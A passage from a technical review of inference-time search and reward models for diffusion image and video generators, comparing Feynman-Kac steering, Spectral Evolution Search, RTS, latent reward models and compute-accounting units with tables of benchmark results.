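The potentials along a path must multiply to exp(r(x_0)/a), the tilt of the finished image. This can be met with the difference potential, exp((current score − previous score)/a). In the product, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the final score if the starting score counts as zero. It can also be met with the max potential, which uses the highest score so far and corrects the product at the end. Singhal and colleagues found that the max potential gave better prompt fidelity. The difference potential penalises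 a particle that reaches the top score early, since its score can't improve further. But the max potential can leave the particles less varied.

As k grows without limit, the particles follow q exactly, even if the intermediate scores are crude. Small groups have no such guarantee, and an early scoring error can eliminate a particle that would have become the best image.

The experiments used only four particles and resampled at five points in a 100-step run, with ImageReward as the target. The GenEval results were:

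| Model | One sample | Best-of-4 | Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Steering scored higher than best-of-4 each time, but best-of-4 achieved more than three quarters of steering's gain. Steering's advantage over gradient guidance was larger. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, guidance scored 0.45 and took 20 seconds, while steering scored 0.54 in 8 seconds. Combining the two scored 0.56 but took 55 seconds.

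Step 5 needs a sampler that adds noise, which flow-matching models don't normally use, but this is easy to get around. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that a deterministic flow has stochastic counterparts with the same distribution at every noise level, and *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts steering to flow-matching models. The number of particles also usually stays fixed throughout, which limits how many starting points can be considered. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) instead starts with many noises and prunes them early, so it can consider more.

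### Sampling from the tilted distribution or maximising the reward

The choice of target matters. Suppose 99% of a model's images for some prompt are ordinary and get a reward of 0, while 1% are excellent and get 1. One image in a trillion is broken, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 2. An optimiser that finds the true maximum returns the broken image. Sampling from q with a = 0.2 gives an excellent image about 60% of the time and the broken one about once in 100 million draws, because q also weights each image by how likely the model is to produce it.

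This protection depends on a. In the example, the broken image becomes the most likely result once a falls below about 0.043. Singhal and colleagues describe maximisation as the limit of ever stronger tilting. Another method, SVDD, targets that limit by copying the highest-scoring candidate at each step. The experiments by Singhal and colleagues also came fairly close to maximisation. They used a = 0.1, which gives a particle with an ImageReward 0.5 higher about 148 times the weight in the tilt, and their main results are for the best of four particles. With so few particles, much of the protection comes from drawing every candidate from the model, which is very unlikely to produce a one-in-a-trillion image.

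Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, aim to get high rewards from the tilted distribution without reward hacking. Their particle method, DAS, uses tempering to introduce the reward gradually. As *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains, DAS multiplies the reward term by a factor that rises from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, because estimates from very noisy states are unreliable. Early mistakes then eliminate fewer particles. DAS isn't gradient-free, because it uses the reward gradient to propose each step, then corrects the result by weighting and resampling.

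Kim, Kim and Park report that DAS matched or exceeded the target rewards of fine-tuning methods while preserving the diversity of the images and their scores on other rewards. Diversity and other rewards are sensible checks because an optimiser that exploits one reward model tends to produce similar images, which other reward models often rate lower. The result supports the claim that DAS over-optimises less than fine-tuning at a similar reward, but it is weaker evidence of image quality as judged by people.

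### Spectral Evolution Search

Resampling can still reduce variety, because copies of the same particle tend to end up alike. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) tracked the diversity of SDXL images during a search and found that particle methods converged early to similar images. The weights they give for their version include no tempering, so their finding doesn't contradict the results for DAS.

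SES searches over the initial noise, so it works with both deterministic and stochastic samplers. A typical SDXL latent has 4 channels of 128 by 128 values, or 65,536 numbers. That is far too many to explore with a few hundred images, so SES searches only the coarse, low-frequency part of the noise.

SES separates this part with a wavelet transform. In the version it uses, each level replaces every 2 by 2 block with one coarse value (the sum of the block divided by two) and three detail values that record the differences within the block. The next level repeats this on only the coarse values. After J levels, there is one coarse value for every 4^J original values. The default J = 4 leaves 256 coarse values in the SDXL example, each summarising a 16 by 16 block. The transform is orthogonal, so it can be reversed exactly, and the coarse values of white Gaussian noise are independent and standard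 normal.

SES then runs the cross-entropy method, an evolutionary search that maintains a Gaussian distribution over good solutions:

1. Draw one initial noise, split it, and freeze its high-frequency part for the whole search.
2. Give every coarse value a search distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the same as in ordinary noise.
3. Draw 10 sets of coarse values, join each to the frozen part, and run the sampler.
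4. Score the images and keep the 5 best sets found so far, known as the elites.
5. Set the mean and variance of each coarse value to those of the elites, and return to the third step.
6. When the budget runs out, draw the final coarse values from the latest distribution.

The update in the fifth step is

new mean = (1 − γ) · (mean of the elites) + γ · (old mean)

and the variance follows the same rule. Ye and colleagues describe γ as a smoothing factor that prevents the search from settling too soon. Its default value is 0.00001, so in practice the elites replace the old distribution almost entirely. The mean moves away from zero and the variance shrinks. The coarse values therefore don't remain standard normal, but they make up only one part in 256 of the noise, and the frozen remainder is an ordinary draw.

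With 200 images per prompt, SES reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.55 on SDXL, compared with 5.22 without a search and 6.35 for best-of-N. Zero-order search (6.21) and search over paths (5.92) both scored below best-of-N. On FLUX.1-dev, SES scored 7.03 and best-of-N 6.80. SES also led on the other four rewards for both models. It did not lead in every comparison on the older Stable Diffusion v1.5, where a particle method reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.19 and SES 6.11. SES continued to improve with larger budgets, and it also worked with previews that needed less compute than full sampling runs. Rewards that the search did not optimise generally rose too.

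The ablation, which changes one part of the method at a time, also used the Aesthetic Score on SDXL and 200 images:

| What the search changes | Search method | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies, J = 4 (default) | Cross-entropy | 6.49 |
| Low frequencies, J = 2 | Cross-entropy | 6.38 |
| Low frequencies, J = 6 | Cross-entropy | 6.29 |
| Low frequencies, J = 4 | Random | 6.28 |
| All frequencies | Cross-entropy | 5.96 |
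| High frequencies only | Cross-entropy | 5.84 |
| A random subspace of the same size | Cross-entropy | 5.66 |

The random subspace shows that searching fewer numbers isn't enough. Because 255 of every 256 dimensions are high-frequency, a random direction is almost entirely high-frequency too. Cross-entropy search over all frequencies did much worse than best-of-N's 6.35 in the main experiment, presumably because five elites provide little information about 65,536 separate means and variances. Random search over low frequencies didn't beat best-of-N either. The improvement comes from combining the small low-frequency subspace with a search that learns.

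Ye and colleagues also tried SES with a reward that has no gradient. They prompted Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model, to judge images in the role of a photographer, artist, researcher or designer and return a written score out of 10. Replies that the program couldn't read scored zero. With the researcher role, which favoured a clear and isolated subject, the search removed background clutter. With the photographer role, it strengthened light and shadow.

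### Why low frequencies have more effect

Ye and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly each frequency in the initial noise affects the finished latent. During sampling, the state is a mixture

c(t) · (clean latent) + s(t) · (noise)

with c rising from 0 to 1 and s falling from 1 to 0. The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The change to the noise is small enough for a linear approximation.
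- The network acts on each spatial frequency separately.
- At each frequency, the network is the best possible linear denoiser, known as a Wiener filter.
- The power of clean latents falls with frequency f as P(f) ∝ f^(−β).

A Wiener filter trusts a frequency according to its signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = c²P(f)/s². Let W = SNR/(1 + SNR), which rises from 0 to 1 during the run. If ξ is the size of the change at frequency f, then

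d(ln ξ)/dt = (1 − W) · s′/s + W · c′/c

where a prime means the rate of change over time. While noise dominates, W is near 0 and the change shrinks in proportion to s. Once the signal dominates, W is near 1 and the change grows in proportion to c. Ye and colleagues treat this as a sudden switch at the moment when SNR = 1, which is when s/c = √P(f). Adding up the shrinkage before the switch and the growth after it gives the total gain:

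G(f) ≈ s/c at the switch = √P(f) ∝ f^(−β/2)

High frequencies emerge from the noise later, so changes to them shrink for longer. Treating the switch as sudden doesn't affect the result, because the right-hand side of the rate equation is exactly half the derivative of ln(c²P(f) + s²), and integrating that over the whole run also gives √P(f). This also makes intuitive sense, since white noise has equal power at every frequency, so a sampler that turns it into latents with power P(f) has to scale each frequency by √P(f).

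Photographs have a β of about 2. Ye and colleagues measured a β of about 1.29 for latents from SDXL's encoder, so each doubling of the frequency should reduce the effect by about 36%. They tested this by adding equally large changes to SDXL's initial noise in each of eight frequency bands and averaging the results over 100 prompts. The effect fell steadily with frequency and closely followed a power law.

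The decline is gradual, so high frequencies still matter somewhat. A real network also doesn't filter each frequency separately. Moving an object, for example, changes both its outline and its fine texture. The formula describes only how much the latent changes, and the evidence for the reward comes from the ablation.

### Combining initial and intermediate noise

SES changes only the initial noise, and Feynman-Kac steering selects among paths already under way. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RTS, which searches both the initial noise and the noise added later. RTS alternates between two kinds of round.

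A coarse round draws three neighbours of the current noise, each the same length as the original, and scores them. It then adds up the three directions, each weighted by how much it improved the score, as a substitute for the gradient. A fine round draws new neighbours biased towards this combined direction. If one of them scores higher than the current noise, it becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the search restarts from a random draw. The combined direction is a crude substitute because it can only mix three random directions out of many thousands. As printed, the formula also divides by the sum of the scores, which can be negative with ImageReward, and the direction would then be reversed.

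RTS runs four such rounds on the initial noise, then two at each of six later steps, where it scores a one-step estimate of the finished image to save compute. It chooses these six steps by compressing the sampling path to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and selecting the points where the path bends most sharply. These points fall mostly in the middle of the run. The search over later noise again requires a stochastic sampler.

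Dai and colleagues tested the parts on FLUX.1-dev with ImageReward as the target. Every search had 1,000 function evaluations, enough for 20 full images.

| Method | ImageReward (target) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.916 | 0.652 |
| Best-of-N | 1.319 | 0.710 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 1.368 | 0.721 |
| RTS, initial noise only | 1.420 | 0.741 |
| RTS, later noise only | 1.418 | 0.732 |
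| RTS, initial noise and every later step | 1.407 | 0.737 |
| RTS, initial noise and six evenly spaced steps | 1.440 | 0.742 |
| RTS, initial noise and six sharp bends | 1.470 | 0.754 |

Searching at every later step did slightly worse than leaving the later noise alone. Dai and colleagues suggest that intervening early disrupts the picture's layout. The fixed budget may also explain the result, because searching at every step leaves less compute for each. Searching at six evenly spaced steps gave about two fifths of the gain in ImageReward from adding the later search, and choosing the sharp bends gave the rest.

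## How light can the reward model be?

Searches like those above usually count their budget in function evaluations, which leaves out the cost of scoring. A reward call has three parts: denoising a latent far enough to score it, decoding it into pixels, and running the reward model. Yu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TTSnap*, list how much arithmetic each part takes for two generators, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs):

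| One call | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising step | 9.93 | 5.98 |
| Decoder | 1.24 | 4.97 |
| PickScore or HPSv2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ImageReward | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Generating a FLUX.1-dev image with 20 denoising steps takes about 200 TFLOPs, and PickScore accounts for roughly a thousandth of that, so shrinking a scorer of this kind saves almost no compute.

When a search scores previews, the one-step estimates of the finished image, the extra compute goes to decoding and scoring, because each denoising step already produces the estimate. On SDXL, this adds 86% to the compute for each scored step, nearly all of it from the decoder. A search can therefore use less compute by skipping the decoder or by stopping weak candidates early. Shrinking the scorer matters mainly when it is a large vision-language model or when the generator needs only one step.

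### Fewer parameters, less time or less memory

Papers call a model "light" if it has few parameters, runs quickly or needs little memory, but a model with one of these properties may lack the others.

Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, reduced the time and memory needed for scoring without shrinking the language model that does it. They generate images with SANA-Sprint, a one-step model. The standard verifier decodes each image, encodes it again with CLIP, and passes the result to a language model with half a billion parameters, which answers whether the image matches the prompt. The probability of the answer is the score. Their alternative, VHS, gives the language model the activations from layer 7 of the generator's 20 layers, so it doesn't need the later layers, the decoder or CLIP.

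Generating and checking one candidate took 277 ms with the standard verifier and 102 ms with VHS, a 63% reduction. With VHS, the winning candidate must still pass through the remaining layers and the decoder, which adds about 155 ms, so the reduction for a complete run is smaller. It was 54% for best-of-six (from 1,662 to 767 ms) and 34% for best-of-two. Peak memory for six candidates fell from 22.2 to 12.6 GB.

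Skipping the decoder doesn't always help. Bucciarelli and colleagues also tried giving the language model the finished latent. With 1,100 ms per prompt, this version had time for seven candidates and the standard verifier for only four, but it scored 74.7% on GenEval, compared with 78.8% for the standard verifier and 80.5% for VHS. The researchers attribute this to the latent describing appearance better than content. On another one-step generator, PixArt-α-DMD, checking the latent took 165 ms, while decoding the image and checking that took 145 ms. PixArt-α-DMD's autoencoder compresses less, so the language model processed 4,096 image tokens instead of the 1,024 it gets from SANA-Sprint.

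The quality gain from VHS is less certain than the speed. The verifiers were trained on labels from GenEval's own checker, so GenEval is not an independent test of them. VHS's lead over the standard verifier also shrank to 0.5 points at 1,650 ms, when there was time to score 15 candidates with VHS and six with the standard verifier.

### Turning a generator into a reward model

VHS still needs a separate language model. Two other designs attach a small scoring network, or head, to a pretrained diffusion model and train it on human preferences.

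*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces DiNa-LRM, a reward model that uses the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Diffusion models learn from noisy latents, so a clean latent is an unfamiliar input. DiNa-LRM therefore adds noise to a latent before scoring it, even when the image is finished.

Noise hides some of the differences between two images, which makes it harder to tell which one people would prefer. DiNa-LRM builds this uncertainty into its training. With t running from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise, it models the probability that people prefer the chosen image as

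P = Φ((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / √(2u(t))), with u(t) = 2t² + 0.01

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 0.2 in the score means a 92% probability for clean latents but only 60% at t = 0.4. When two scores are close, the training signal is also weaker at high noise, so pairs that have lost most of their detail have less influence.

Averaged over four sets of human choices, DiNa-LRM predicted the preferred image 71.5% of the time. Combining features from three noise levels raised this to 72.5%. Without the noise-dependent uncertainty, accuracy was 70.7% with one noise level and 70.4% with three, so combining levels helped only when the model was trained with that uncertainty. A version trained only on clean latents reached 64.9%. HPSv3, a pixel-based reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, reached 74.8%.

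DiNa-LRM trades some accuracy for much lower compute. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator with reward gradients, DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3 and 71% less computation for the reward. The gradient no longer has to pass through the decoder, which should also help gradient-based latent optimisation, but they measured only fine-tuning. The noise added for scoring also makes the score random. When they scored the same pairs ten times at t = 0.4, on average 2.3% of a pair's decisions differed from its majority decision. An optimiser that compares nearly identical candidates should therefore use the same scoring noise for all of them.

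DiT-Reward, released in June 2026, is much larger. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, used all of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with about 8 billion parameters, and added only a trace of noise. They trained it on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. It beat HPSv3 on all four preference benchmarks, though by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. They also timed both models on 512 by 512 images, one at a time on a single GPU:

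| Reward model | Input | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Pixels | 89 ms | 16.0 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Pixels | 154 ms | 27.2 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Latent | 54 ms | 16.1 GB |

DiT-Reward is faster than HPSv3 only when it gets the latent directly, because it has to encode pixels back into a latent first. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 16.1 GB of memory barely holds its 8-billion-parameter backbone, and its text encoders add another 5 billion parameters, so the latent timing probably assumes that the generator has already encoded the prompt. DiT-Reward saves no memory compared with HPSv3.

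It is unclear whether a smaller backbone would be good enough. When Yang and colleagues switched to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, accuracy on HPDv3, a recent dataset of human preferences, fell from 77.6% to 71.5%. DiNa-LRM reached 75.0% on HPDv3 with half of that model, so much of the drop may come from the training method. Liu and colleagues found no improvement from backbones with 7 and 12 billion parameters, but they used only some of the layers and did little tuning.

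Both designs work only with generators that share their latent space. Liu and colleagues could use a reward model trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to fine-tune the Large version because the two have compatible latents. A generator with a different autoencoder needs a new reward model, or its latents must first be decoded to pixels, which is slower.

### Scoring half-denoised videos

Early scoring is especially useful for video, where one sample can take more than a minute to generate. *LatSearch* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) scores video latents before denoising is finished. Training labels for this are hard to get because people and existing reward models can judge only finished videos.

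Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 videos from 1,000 prompts and saved latents from intermediate steps. Each finished video received separate scores r for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. They then gave each intermediate latent z_t a share of those scores that depends on its similarity to the finished latent z_0:

s_t = ½ · (1 + cosine similarity of z_t and z_0)

target = s_t · r

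An almost purely noisy latent is nearly perpendicular to the finished one, so it still gets about half the score. The similarity indicates only how much of the video has formed, so all the information about quality comes from r.

The reward model, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, is trained on two equally weighted losses. The regression loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the target, and it trains the model to predict the size of the score. The preference loss, the same pairwise loss used to train ImageReward and similar models, trains it to rank latents in the order of their finished videos' quality. Adding the preference loss raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by about 3 percentage points at each of the five steps tested. The similarity weighting also improved results on VBench-2.0, an automatic video benchmark, where the search scored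 53.84 with it and 52.31 when every step received the full score.

LatSearch starts with several similar noises, six by default, and scores them after steps 10, 15 and 20 of 50. Each time, it draws candidates at random with probabilities that rise with the reward, and keeps one copy of every candidate drawn. After step 20, only the candidate with the best record continues. The random draws reduce the search's dependence on small errors in the reward model. The results for Wan2.1-1.3B, an open video generator, were:

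| Method | Seconds per video | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 77 | 51.90 |
| Search scoring finished videos with VideoReward | 284 | 52.80 |
| LatSearch | 182 | 53.84 |
| EvoSearch, with DPM-Solver++ | 784 | 55.01 |
| LatSearch, with DPM-Solver++ | 164 | 55.25 |

LatSearch matched EvoSearch, an evolutionary search that scores finished videos, in 79% less time. DPM-Solver++ is a different sampler, and the table has no result for it without search, so the gain of 1.94 points with the standard sampler is the cleaner estimate of what the search adds. Gains were smaller on a 14-billion-parameter generator (1.03 points) and at 720p (0.80 points).

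Scoring latents saved time mainly by letting the search drop candidates sooner, not by making scoring faster. In a separate breakdown of the time, EvoSearch spent 757 seconds on denoising, 32 on decoding and 2 on the reward model, while LatSearch spent 156, 2 and 1. Denoising accounted for about 95% of the difference.

### Why scorers misrank previews

Image searches can also drop candidates early by decoding a preview and scoring it with an ordinary reward model. But previews from early in a run are blurry, which is also why they mislead guidance, and a score that depends on fine detail reflects the blur more than the final image.

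Yu and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the ranking of previews with that of the finished images, using FLUX.1-dev with 20 steps. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. For ImageReward, τ was only 0.10 at step 3, 0.27 at step 5 and 0.62 at step 10. A τ of 0.27 means that about 64% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

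Their remedy, noise-aware distillation, trains the reward model to predict, from a preview, the original model's score for the finished image, so it needs no human labels. Yu and colleagues generated eight images for each of 5,000 prompts, saved the previews, and trained the model to minimise the squared error. They started with the nearly clean previews of step 15 and worked back to step 1, with one pass over the data per step. Training took two hours on four A100 GPUs per reward model and raised ImageReward's τ at step 5 to 0.46, or about 73% of pairs ordered correctly. Distillation doesn't make the model larger, but each step needs its own weights, so a search that prunes at three steps needs three versions of the model.

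TTSnap uses these scorers at steps 5, 7 and 12, keeping 40%, 50% and 60% of the remaining candidates. By the paper's compute formula, 4,000 TFLOPs is then enough for about 50 starting noises, compared with 20 for best-of-N. The final ImageReward was 1.566 for TTSnap, 1.501 for best-of-N and 1.525 for pruning with the unmodified scorer. With PickScore, TTSnap needed 2,400 TFLOPs to match best-of-N at 4,000. Gains on SDXL were smaller, partly because its decoder needs a lot of compute. All these figures use the same rewards that the search was optimising, so they show that TTSnap raises those rewards efficiently but not that its pictures are better.

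*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) argues that a preview's blur is less of an obstacle than the choice of judge. A preview may lack texture but already show how many objects there will be and where. Keystone turns a prompt into specific questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas, and an off-the-shelf multimodal model called Jev gives a probability for each answer. The lowest probability becomes the score, because one wrong detail is enough to fail the prompt. To check positions, Keystone also compares boxes drawn around the objects.

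Fan and colleagues took pairs of candidates in which one finished image was right and the other wrong, and measured how often each judge picked the right one from previews at step 8 of 40:

| Judge | Counting | Two objects | Colours | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 86% | 73% | 62% | 87% |
| VQAScore | 74% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| HPSv2.1 | 66% | 58% | 50% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 61% | 52% | 57% |

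ImageReward reached only 72% for counting and 66% for position even on finished images, so blur explains only part of its failure. Keystone did better on both using the previews.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Keystone starts eight candidates, keeps four at step 8 and two at step 16, and finishes those two. It used 144 function evaluations and scored 0.82 on GenEval, while best-of-4 with VQAScore used 160 and scored 0.76. With VQAScore as the judge, the same pruning schedule scored 0.77, so most of the improvement comes from Keystone's judge.

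Keystone is light only in generator compute. It calls the judge 14 times per image, and the count of function evaluations doesn't include those calls. Its position questions also apply GenEval's rule for comparing boxes, which probably helps it on that benchmark. But on average across four generators, it also beat best-of-N on two other benchmarks, which use different checks. It still beat best-of-N with the same generator compute when Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, replaced Jev.

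Keystone's results don't make noise-aware training unnecessary. Object counts and positions appear early, but the general preference scores in TTSnap also depend on details that appear later.

### Are lighter scorers easier to exploit?

Latent scorers may be easier to exploit. A latent scorer never receives the decoded image, so it can miss faults that appear only in pixels, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Skipping the decoder also gives an optimiser a more direct route to patterns that raise the score without improving the picture. However, a backbone that has learned to generate images may be better at recognising implausible shapes.

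The closest direct evidence comes from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by reinforcement learning, once with DiT-Reward scoring latents and once with HPSv3 scoring pixels. Reward hacking became visible around step 1,020 in both runs. HPSv3 led to excessive saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, unwanted faces and weaker agreement with the prompt. Over the matched checkpoints, GPT-5 gave the DiT-Reward images an average of 7.41 out of 10 and the HPSv3 images 7.18. This is some evidence that latent scorers aren't much easier to exploit than pixel scorers, but it comes from one pair of large models.

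With DiNa-LRM, reward hacking appeared only in longer training. Liu and colleagues held out PickScore, and during 150 steps of fine-tuning it rose along with the target reward, and faster than in a matching run with HPSv3. Much longer runs used a different training method and had no pixel-based comparison. In those runs, PickScore levelled off or fell, and the generator began adding people the prompt hadn't mentioned and drifting towards an anime style.

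*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a lightweight model trained to penalise visual artifacts reduced reward hacking. A small scorer can therefore be useful alongside others, but this result doesn't show how well it would work as the only target.

None of these experiments tested latent optimisation itself. A suitable test would train small and large scorers on the same preferences, each in a pixel and a latent version. It would match them for accuracy on ordinary images, since a small scorer might otherwise do worse simply because it is less accurate. Each scorer would then guide the same optimiser from the same starting noises, and people would compare the images at several points in the run. The scorer would be most exploitable if people stopped seeing improvement earliest while its own score kept rising. The test could also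 decode each optimised latent, encode it again and rescore it. If the score dropped much more than it does for ordinary images, that would suggest the optimiser had found a pattern that exists only in the latent.

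## How much quality does extra compute buy?

Researchers measure a search's budget in function evaluations, reward evaluations, seconds on a stated GPU, and peak memory. Two methods that match in one unit can differ widely in another, so the winner of a comparison can depend on which unit the researchers held equal.

### Units that change the ranking

Function evaluations are a fair measure of compute when denoising takes nearly all the time, but they leave out decoding, scoring and backward passes. Dai and colleagues gave every search 1,000 function evaluations on FLUX.1-dev, where best-of-N took 196.5 seconds and Feynman-Kac steering took 239.1. Best-of-N could have generated about four more images in the extra time, on top of its 20. The gap was wider on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where 1,000 function evaluations took 52 seconds with RTS and 107 with Noise Trajectory Search, which tries several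 candidates at every denoising step.

Ye and colleagues prefer to measure compute in reward evaluations because these count how many candidates a search has examined. In their main experiments, every reward evaluation requires a finished image, which takes 50 denoising steps for best-of-N. Counting reward evaluations puts particle methods at a disadvantage, because they normally score rough previews that the denoising steps produce anyway. Four particles scored at five points use 20 reward evaluations but no more denoising than best-of-4. They are therefore compared with best-of-4 when function evaluations are equal, but with best-of-20 when reward evaluations are equal.

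Two published comparisons that count compute differently rank particle methods and best-of-N in opposite orders. With ImageReward as the target and equal function evaluations, Dai and colleagues measured 1.368 for Feynman-Kac steering, a particle method, and 1.319 for best-of-N. With 200 reward evaluations on SDXL, Ye and colleagues measured 1.40 for a particle filter and 1.54 for best-of-N. The generators and particle methods also differ, so the unit of compute may not explain the whole reversal.

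Counting function evaluations or reward evaluations understates the compute that gradient methods use. One gradient iteration on a one-step model counts as one of each, but the backward pass makes it slower than generating and scoring an image. Ma and colleagues counted each iteration as three forward runs.

Running time in seconds includes everything the method does, but it depends on the GPU, the batch size and the quality of the code. Memory differs from the other three measures because it sets a limit. A method that needs 24 GB can't run as configured on a 16 GB card.

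### Diminishing returns of best-of-N

Suppose the scores of a model's images for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected score of the best of N images is then

m + s · e(N), with e(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The integrand weights each x by the probability density that one of the N images scores x and the other N − 1 score less.

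| N | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Going from 200 images to 1,000 adds 0.50 standard deviations, which is less than the gain from the second image. The returns shrink because the chance that an image scores above x falls roughly like exp(−x²/2), so e(N) grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N).

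Real scores fit this calculation fairly well. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) reports an average Aesthetic Score of 5.993 for FLUX-schnell, 6.527 for best-of-60 and 6.651 for best-of-200. Dividing the two gains over FLUX-schnell by e(60) = 2.32 and e(200) = 2.75 gives nearly equal standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.24.

The gain from best-of-N also depends on s, so it is larger for models whose images vary more in score. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, best-of-200 raised the Aesthetic Score by 1.13 on SDXL and by 0.61 on FLUX.1-dev, a newer model that started from a higher score. These gains imply standard deviations of about 0.41 and 0.22.

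### Getting more from the same number of images

The normal calculation also lets us compare other searches with best-of-N. The table below shows Ye and colleagues' results from optimising SDXL images for the Aesthetic Score with 200 reward evaluations. The last column uses the standard deviation of 0.41 to estimate how many ordinary images best-of-N would need to reach the same score.

| Method | How it uses 200 evaluations | Aesthetic Score | Equivalent best-of-N |
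|---|---|---|---|
| No search | None | 5.22 | 1 |
| Search over paths | 10 rounds, 5 states, 4 branches each | 5.92 | 15 |
| Zero-order search | 20 rounds of 10 neighbours | 6.21 | 75 |
| SVDD | 10 steps, 5 particles, 4 candidates each | 6.23 | 85 |
| Demon | 4 candidate noises at each of 50 steps | 6.34 | 190 |
| Best-of-N | 200 independent images | 6.35 | 200 |
| Particle filter | 8 particles scored at 25 steps | 6.36 | 220 |
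| SES | 20 rounds of 10 images | 6.55 | 1,000 |

SES therefore did about as well with 200 images as best-of-N should do with 1,000. This estimate is rough, since the 0.06 variation in SES's score between random seeds is alone enough to put the equivalent anywhere from about 500 to 1,500 images. Best-of-N, Demon and the particle filter are effectively tied. On FLUX.1-dev, where best-of-N gains less, it should need roughly 7,000 images to match SES's score of 7.03.

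Ye and colleagues extended the SDXL experiment to 1,000 reward evaluations. Best-of-N levelled off after about 200, while SES kept improving to the end. The normal calculation predicts that best-of-N should gain only 0.2 points over that range. SES can keep improving because its search distribution never collapses to a point, so later batches still vary.

The search can also use lower-quality previews. For SDXL, Ye and colleagues scored previews from a Latent Consistency Model, a distilled network that needs only four steps, and then generated the final image with the full sampler. This cut the time by about 85%. Previews are sufficient because SES uses the scores only to rank candidates, and losing some detail doesn't change the ranking much. The time fell by a slightly smaller percentage than the number of denoising steps, presumably because decoding and scoring a preview take as long as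 before.

Flow-matching models can produce previews by taking larger steps, without a second network. On FLUX.1-dev and the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image, SES with 10-step previews scored higher than best-of-N, zero-order search and search over paths did with full 50-step images.

Previews can speed up any search that scores finished images, though. With 85% less time per candidate, best-of-N could try almost seven times as many in the same total time, which would add about 0.6 standard deviations if the previews ranked them perfectly. The SDXL test in which every method used previews is therefore fairer, and SES led there too.

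Shortening the sampler for the final image as well lowers the scores. With 200 reward evaluations on SDXL, SES reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.49 with a 50-step sampler and 6.27 with a different, 20-step sampler. When ImageReward was the target, it fell from 1.60 to 1.23. The shorter runs used the same number of reward evaluations but 60% fewer function evaluations.

### What a gradient adds

Gradient methods can reach scores that sampling almost never reaches. Hwang and Sung timed several of them on FLUX-schnell, using one A6000 GPU and optimising for the Aesthetic Score. The first three optimised rows in the table use soft regularisers, which penalise the noise for becoming less Gaussian. MPGR is an earlier penalty from the same group. Gradient preconditioning instead reshapes each gradient so that the update resembles white noise.

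| Method | Iterations | Seconds | Aesthetic Score (target) | PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | Not reported | 5.993 | 0.219 |
| ReNO's penalty | 200 | 232.0 | 7.058 | 0.219 |
| DNO's penalty | 200 | 255.4 | 7.024 | 0.218 |
| MPGR | 200 | 235.5 | 7.133 | 0.220 |
| Gradient preconditioning | 60 | 69.7 | 7.120 | 0.220 |
| Gradient preconditioning | 200 | 232.2 | 8.908 | 0.220 |

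Preconditioning matched the best penalty in 30% of the time, and with equal time it gained about two and a half times as much. Each iteration takes about 1.16 seconds with either method, because the preconditioning step accounts for only 0.04% of the run time, so the whole advantage comes from each update achieving more. Hwang and Sung also tried four strengths for each penalty, and the highest score was 7.23, so the penalties weren't badly tuned.

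Best-of-N does much worse on this task. If a gradient iteration takes as long as three forward runs, 60 iterations take as long as generating about 180 ordinary images. Best-of-200 reached only 6.651. If scores are normally distributed, matching MPGR's 7.133 would take roughly half a million images. The score of 8.908 is about 12 standard deviations above the mean, which no feasible number of samples would reach.

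### A higher reward or a better picture?

The results for SES and gradient preconditioning are mostly scores on the target reward, as are most published curves of compute against performance. As with DNO's results, these scores alone can't show that the pictures are better, because exploiting the reward model's errors would raise them too.

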